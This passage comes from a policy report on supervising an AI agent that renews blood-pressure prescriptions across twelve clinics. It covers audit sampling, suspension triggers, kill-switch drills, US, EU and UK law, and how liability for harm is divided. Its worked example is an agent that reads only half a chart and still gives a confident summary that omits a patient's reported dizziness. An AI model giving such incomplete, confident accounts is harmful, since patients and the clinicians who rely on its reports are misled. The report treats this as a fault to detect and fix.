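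The clinics could copy both types of review, with the period of approving every renewal as the focused review and the weekly sample as the ongoing one. Ongoing review should work better for the agent than for a surgeon who performs a rare operation six times a year, because the agent makes hundreds of decisions a week and so produces far more data.

In other respects, the agent needs stricter treatment than a surgeon. Each update should start a new focused review. A surgeon's mistake usually doesn't implicate her colleagues, but all twelve clinics run the same software, so a fault found at one could affect the others. Fairness usually requires a hospital to hold a hearing before it damages a surgeon's career, but an agent has no career to protect, so the clinics can suspend it on suspicion and investigate afterwards.

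US hospitals must report to a national database when they restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over her competence, so the record stays with her if she changes hospitals. Under the 2025 guidance, a hospital that withdraws an agent may tell others about the fault but does not have to.

### When authority should change

A downgrade to A2 is enough if the agent's drafts are still useful. If they are not, the clinics should suspend the agent. A downgrade would not be enough for the fault in the woman's case, because a clinician who relied on the agent's summary would also miss the phone call.

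| Event | Immediate step | What restores authority |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or rule | Downgrade to A2 | Stored tests, then a set number of approved renewals |
| New guideline or drug warning | Downgrade for the patients it affects | The pharmacist revises the limits and the approvers sign them |
| Two errors in a weekly sample, or a sudden change in escalations | Downgrade to A2 | Reviewers find and fix the cause, or show that it was chance |
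| Serious harm or a near miss that the agent may have caused | Suspend | Staff fix the cause and add the case to the stored tests |
| Missing or altered logs | Suspend | IT staff restore the logs and account for the gap |

One good run of the stored tests after an update is weak evidence that the agent works well. CHAI cites a study in which an agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers chose. A new version that scores three points higher may be no better than the old one, so the clinics should run the tests several times on both versions.

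Guideline changes are easy to miss because they don't change the software. Suppose a new guideline lowers the blood pressure target to below 130/80. The agent's written limits would still allow it to renew an unchanged dose for patients at 135/85, and an auditor who compared its work only with those limits would find no errors. Someone, probably the chief pharmacist, should be responsible for comparing the limits with current guidance.

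Drift can show up in simple counts before it appears in the audit. If the agent normally escalates 28% of 1,000 weekly requests, chance alone will rarely move that rate by more than three percentage points. A fall to 20% in one week would justify a downgrade even if the audit sample contained no errors, because a broken connection to the phone notes would cause such a fall.

When two errors turn up in a sample, reviewers can read the other 150 releases from the same week, which takes about five hours at two minutes each. They would expect three more errors at an error rate of 2% and fewer than one at 0.5%, so the extra reading often helps to separate a real problem from bad luck. Meanwhile, approving the 40 daily releases takes clinicians only about 20 minutes a day, so acting on a false alarm adds little work.

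They also need to decide who acts. Duke-Margolis (2026), Duke University's health policy institute, says a health system should define who owns the risks of a clinical AI tool throughout its life. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* similarly calls for clarity about who has control and how staff report harm. The lisinopril record lets any clinician or pharmacist pause the agent. They should not have to prove a fault first, since an unnecessary pause does far less damage than a week's delay while a committee meets. The gateway should also pause releases automatically when logs go missing. The vendor may stop its own software but should not be able to restart it in the clinics.

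The Digital Medicine Society describes the sequence as pause, recalibrate and retire, with a named steward for each model and a safety board above the stewards. If the clinics suspend the agent three times in six months and cannot explain why, they should retire it by revoking its credentials. They should keep its logs, because a patient may report harm long after the agent is retired.

Utah's AI office gave a public example of partial withdrawal when it proposed dropping flecainide from Doctronic's list. Narrowing the list protects the patients most at risk without taking the service from everyone else. Outsiders can also use the pilot's published agreement rates to question the decision to continue it, which is usually not possible with a hospital's internal audit.

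### Care after the agent stops

Stopping the agent does not undo the orders it has already placed. If the phone-note fault lasted ten weeks, some 2,000 patients received renewals from an agent that had no access to their phone notes. The audit records should let staff list every patient whose order came from the faulty version. Staff can cancel orders that pharmacists have not yet dispensed, then search the remaining patients' phone notes and ring those who reported symptoms. Without version numbers in the logs, they would have to check every renewal since launch.

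New requests keep arriving too. When the agent is working normally, clinicians spend about 80 minutes a day approving the 160 requests that it isn't authorised to release. If the clinics suspend it completely, clinicians must handle all 200 daily requests from the charts, which takes six hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each. The clinics must then find more than five extra hours of clinician time a day, possibly for weeks.

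The clinics could sort requests by how many tablets each patient has left and answer those with the fewest first. Clinicians or pharmacists could issue short bridging supplies where the law allows. The clinics could also borrow staff from one another, although all twelve will be short-staffed at the same time. Patients who expected an instant reply need a message with a realistic waiting time and a phone number.

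The lisinopril record requires staff to test the pause every three months. Pressing the button and seeing the agent stop takes a minute, but it does not test whether clinicians can keep up with the queue without it. At least one test a year should last a full working day, with clinicians handling every request from the chart. If they cannot finish by the evening, the clinics cannot safely turn the agent off, and they should add staff or reduce the number of requests it handles.

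## What the law allows and who answers for harm

The six people who sign the lisinopril record can decide how their twelve clinics work, but they cannot change who may prescribe. If the law reserves prescribing to licensed practitioners, letting an agent release renewals by itself breaks that law, however good the agent's audit results are. The developer may also need a regulator's clearance before selling the agent. A patient injured by a lawful, cleared agent may still sue.

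Permission under one of these bodies of law does not carry over to another, so an agent with FDA clearance could still have no legal power to prescribe. DiMe's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era* points out that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, and that separate frameworks cover AI tools and clinicians' accountability for using them.

### When the FDA treats software as a device

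In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of device regulation. The FDA explains how it applies the exemption in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's results or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
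- It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

An A3 agent fails the last two conditions, because it acts instead of advising a professional and nobody reviews its reasons before the order goes out. Software that advises patients directly is also outside the exemption. The A1 version of the renewal agent probably qualifies if it shows the readings and notes behind its advice. The A2 version could reasonably qualify if the approval screen shows the same sources, but is unlikely to if the clinician sees only the agent's summary. The conditions concern what the developer intends, so an exempt product does not become a device because a clinic allows ten seconds to review each draft, even though its clinicians are then relying on the agent.

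Software that fails the exemption is a device only if it also has a medical purpose, such as treating disease, and Congress exempted administrative software separately. A developer would struggle to argue that renewing a prescription is clerical when the agent checks potassium and asks about dizziness before it decides. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* warns that many autonomous tools, particularly those that analyse images, laboratory data or heart recordings, may need FDA clearance or authorisation, and adds that billing is a separate matter. The AMA has proposed billing codes for algorithmic analyses that involve no physician at the point of care, so a hospital could have a code for a tool that it may not lawfully use.

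The exemption leaves most checking to hospitals. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the law professor Glenn Cohen says that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI, though he also thinks that putting everything through the FDA would often be too slow and expensive. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used as decision support without FDA clearance, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside validation study. The law has good reason to treat software that acts alone differently, because no clinician stands between it and the patient, as one did with the Epic model.

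### Decisions that states reserve to licensed people

US states decide who may practise medicine and prescribe, and they wrote those laws for people. Utah therefore had to waive enforcement before Doctronic's agent could renew prescriptions, and even under H.R. 238 an agent would need a state statute authorising it to prescribe. In other states, the clinics could have a clinician prescribe a year's supply with refills at the annual visit and use the agent only to look for reasons to intervene. The pharmacy would then dispense on the clinician's prescription. If the clinics wanted the agent to renew drugs under a standing order, they would need legal advice on whether software can take a nurse's place.

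Some states have legislated on AI itself. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) is the strictest of the laws considered here. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or produce treatment plans without their review and approval. AI may handle appointments and billing. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. The Act does not cover blood-pressure treatment, but a clinic that extended its renewal agent to antidepressants should ask a lawyer before letting the agent question patients about their mood.

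Texas permits more. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they stay within their licence, tell patients, and review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards. On a plain reading, the law permits an A2 agent. It fits A3 awkwardly, because it requires review of all records and only 50 of the week's 200 releases are reviewed. Reviewing every release afterwards might satisfy that requirement, but it would not license the agent to prescribe.

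California's laws on clinical AI are narrow. SB 1120 applies to health plans and insurers, and reserves decisions to deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary to licensed professionals. AB 3030 requires clinics to include a disclaimer and say how to reach a human when they send patients clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read the message first. AB 489 bars AI from implying that it holds a health licence. The renewal agent chooses among messages that people wrote, so AB 3030 may not apply to it, but the agent's patient notice gives much the same information.

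Federal policy could put some of these laws in doubt. Tyroch's resolution for the AMA cites a December 2025 presidential order against state laws that obstruct national AI policy. A presidential order cannot repeal a state statute, so the clinics should follow the state law until a court or Congress overrides it.

### What the EU requires of hospitals

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for emergency triage, and AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment. EU device rules require that assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions, so a renewal agent would probably be high-risk. The 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

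Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not require them to approve every act, and the oversight should suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. An A3 agent could therefore comply if a trained person watches its releases and can halt them, provided national prescribing law allows the renewals.

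Article 26 covers deployers, which here means hospitals. As Cognizant summarises it, they must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and report serious incidents immediately. They must also keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for a renewal agent because patients often have two or three years to bring a claim. A hospital that deleted its logs after the legal minimum might not be able to show whether the note reader opened the phone note.

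The revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient must prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove that the developer was careless. A hospital that only uses the agent is not its manufacturer, so national negligence law still governs claims against the hospital.

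### What the UK commission recommended

In the UK, only listed professions may prescribe, and software is not on the list. A standing authorisation cannot give software the right to prescribe, although a GP can authorise a year's repeat prescriptions in advance.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises on reform, published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) on 10 September. The MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator, had set up the commission a year earlier, and more than 12,000 people gave evidence. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), they supported AI in healthcare on condition that it meets strong safety standards, has meaningful human oversight and is used openly.

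The commission proposes authorising new AI models in stages, which it compares to L-plates for learner drivers. A model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by performing safely in practice. The regulator would monitor AI devices throughout their working life and have stronger enforcement powers. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that these powers would include fines for manufacturers.

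The commission also discussed agents. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* describes minutes of a meeting held before the final report. Under the approach in those minutes, oversight of AI that makes autonomous decisions would "mirror" the assessment of health professionals, and agents would have to demonstrate capability over time before taking on more complex work. This staged authorisation closely resembles the move from A2 to A3, but it would show only that a product had qualified for wider use. Each hospital would still have to decide whether its own staff and records could support that use.

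The commission wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to have distinct duties. Its recommendation 28, one of 44, is that contracts state who delivers each risk control and meets each regulatory requirement, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. The commission does not want frontline staff "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", HTN reports. The health department would also work with healthcare bodies across the UK to ensure that patients who receive substandard care have access to redress.

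The government agreed on 6 October to take forward all 44 recommendations (Gowling WLG, *AI In Healthcare*, 2026), but no law changes immediately (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026). The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents said that the legal framework for liability was insufficient or had significant gaps (Mondaq, *AI In Healthcare*). People who answer a call for evidence tend to have complaints, so the figures are a poor guide to wider opinion, but the agreement between patients, clinicians and industry is still notable.

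### How the AMA would divide responsibility

The AMA's October framework for agentic AI bases accountability on four factors, which Kallur lists as authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm. On 29 October the association followed this with a more detailed framework on who should answer for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

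The four factors are useful because one person can have some of them without the others. Suppose a clinician approves the woman's renewal, and the agent's summary omits her dizziness because the clinics never gave the agent permission to read phone notes. The factors might apply as follows:

| | Approving clinician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | May refuse this order | Decides what the agent may do and how many drafts each clinician reviews | Decides what the product offers and when it changes |
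| Control | Her own review | Permissions, screen layout, staffing | Model, built-in checks, updates |
| Knowledge | The summary, and the chart if she opens it | Hazard log, audits, staff reports | Test results, faults at other customers |
| Ability to prevent harm | Open the phone notes, if time allows | Grant the permission and test it at every clinic | Make the agent stop when a source is missing |

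The clinician has full authority over the order, but her ability to prevent the harm depends on time and information that the hospital controls. The hospital would therefore bear most of the responsibility in this case. The developer's share would grow if other customers had reported the same fault to the developer and it had told nobody.

Knowledge is the most troublesome factor. A hospital that never audits its agent knows less about the risks than one that checks 50 cases a week, but that ignorance should not excuse it. The sensible reading is that each party answers for what it ought to have known. A court would still apply ordinary negligence and product liability law.

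### One wrong renewal under two arrangements

To win a negligence claim, the woman who broke her wrist must generally show that someone owed her a duty of care, failed to meet a reasonable standard of care, and thereby caused her injury. Causation is hard to prove here because she may not have taken any tablets from the new supply before she fell. She had nine tablets left when she asked for the refill, and she fell nine days after the release. The clinics' lawyers would argue that the renewal did not contribute to her injury.

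Her lawyers would reply that the failure was the missed warning. A clinician who had seen the note would have phoned her and might have lowered the dose that week. The court would have to decide whether the call would probably have prevented the fall. The court would also hear that a receptionist recorded a complaint of dizziness two weeks before the request and nobody followed it up. The clinics might be liable for that even if they had never bought an agent.

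**Approval of each act.** Under A2, the clinician's name is on the order, and an attestation states she reviewed it. Her liability depends on whether a reasonably careful clinician would have opened the chart or relied on the summary. Expert witnesses could disagree, because the profession has no settled practice for reviewing an agent's work. A better screen can make patients safer, but it would also weaken her defence if it had displayed the phone note and she had missed it.

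The hospital usually answers for its employees' negligence, though some US physicians work for separate groups or as contractors. The hospital may also be directly at fault if it withheld the permission, hid the sources or overloaded the queue. A log showing that the clinician approved a draft every nine seconds would count against both her and the managers who set that pace.

In a claim against the developer, the woman could argue that the agent was defective because it produced a confident summary without a warning that it could not read phone notes. The developer would blame the hospital's settings. In the US, it might also rely on the learned intermediary rule, under which makers of drugs and many devices generally owe their warnings to the clinician instead of the patient. It might also deny that software is a product. US courts have not settled that question, although in May 2025 a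 federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed in a case outside medicine.

**Standing authorisation.** Under A3, the woman's own clinician never saw the request, so the clinician has little to answer for unless she knew about the dizziness. The hospital becomes the main defendant because its approvers decided that no clinician needed to review such requests, and its staff set the permissions. The medical director who signed the record might also face a personal claim, but her employer is a more natural target.

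The signed record would be important evidence for both sides. Three thousand clean renewals help to show that delegating was reasonable, but they do not excuse a missing permission, because the question is whether the hospital took reasonable care over this risk. The clinics' hazard log lists an unread phone note as a possible cause of a fall. That entry shows care if staff tested the control for that hazard at every site, but if nobody tested it, the entry shows that they had foreseen the danger.

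The hospital's position is much worse if it had no legal right to let the agent prescribe. In many US states, breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence or as evidence of it, though the woman would still have to prove that the violation caused her fall. The licensing board could act even if nobody had been hurt.

A3 weakens the developer's argument that a clinician stood between its product and the patient, but the cause of the error matters more. If the hospital ignored clear instructions to connect the phone notes, most of the blame stays with the hospital. If the agent opened the note and failed to understand "woozy", the patient's lawyers would focus on the model and its testing. FDA status could also matter, because stricter federal review could leave an injured patient with fewer people to sue. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims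 against a device's manufacturer, while the lighter 510(k) clearance generally does not.

No reported US or UK judgment appears to settle who is liable when a clinical agent issues a wrong prescription without review. Mondaq reports that a legal taskforce has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so the agent cannot be a defendant there. The US has no coordinated national approach, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, which also cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the WHO's European region had liability standards for AI errors.

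### What contracts and insurance can change

A contract between hospital and developer cannot normally take away a patient's right to sue either of them, but it can determine who ultimately pays. Suppose the woman's claim settles for $200,000 and an arbitrator puts 70% of the fault on the developer. The developer's share is $140,000 and the clinics' is $60,000. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees of $50,000, the clinics pay $150,000. Because such a cap can override a careful division of responsibility, the clinics should negotiate it before launch, along with access to the developer's logs and prompt notice of faults found at other sites.

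Insurance also has gaps. Malpractice policies traditionally cover the services of licensed professionals, but an A3 renewal involves no professional at the moment of decision. Mondaq lists policies that don't mention AI among the unresolved problems in the UK. Since January 2026, US insurers have also had optional standard wording that excludes generative AI harm from general liability policies. A hospital could have one policy that excludes professional services and another that excludes software. It should ask its insurers to confirm in writing that they cover the specific acts in the authorisation, and ask again whenever the scope changes.

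### Is the approving clinician unfairly exposed?

Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim* says, from a malpractice insurance perspective, that a practitioner who signs off on an AI's mistake is liable for it. This simple rule gives practitioners a strong reason to check the AI's work, but it assumes that they could have found the mistake. Cognizant argues that it is difficult to hold clinicians accountable for defects deep inside a system unless they can see how confident it is. Seeing the agent's confidence would not have helped with the phone note, because an agent can report high confidence in a conclusion drawn from half a chart.

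Clear liability frameworks ranked highest among the regulatory actions that would build physicians' trust in AI, according to the American Medical Association's *AMA: AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles* (2026), a press release on its annual survey. NewsBreak reports that in November the association adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. It would also hold institutions liable if they require staff to use AI, according to Vesti.ru's *В США медики требуют защитить их от судебных исков за ошибки ИИ*, a Russian summary of an Axios story.

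Holding institutions responsible for the tools they impose is fair, because a clinician who must use the approval queue cannot avoid its flaws. The AMA's demand for protection when physicians reject AI advice is harder to accept without limits. The Kenyan trial suggests that clinicians often disregard good advice. Blanket protection would cover a doctor who ignored a correct warning about a dangerous potassium level as well as one who had good reason to overrule the software. A better law would protect reasonable refusals and let clinicians explain them briefly in the chart.

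Removing the approving clinician's liability would also be a mistake. She is sometimes the last person who could stop a wrong order, and a patient may find it much easier to prove that she ignored a visible note than that a language model was defective. A more moderate proposal in Becker's Hospital Review would make clinicians responsible for appropriate use and for checking in proportion to the risk, developers for design, and health systems for local validation and workflow. *AI in Healthcare*, a presentation of policy options for Virginia's legislature, similarly pairs human-in-the-loop requirements with clearer liability. Lawmakers who require a clinician's approval should specify at the same time what she is liable for.

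Even without a new law, hospitals can promise in writing to defend and indemnify any clinician who follows the review procedure, and give her enough time and information to follow it. The indemnity would cover most of the financial risk, but it would not protect her licence. US malpractice insurers and hospitals must report payments made on a named practitioner's behalf to a national database, and a medical board can investigate her regardless of who paid. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) reports that on 12 November the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability. The boards' involvement matters because they, unlike the AMA, can discipline a doctor for a rushed approval.
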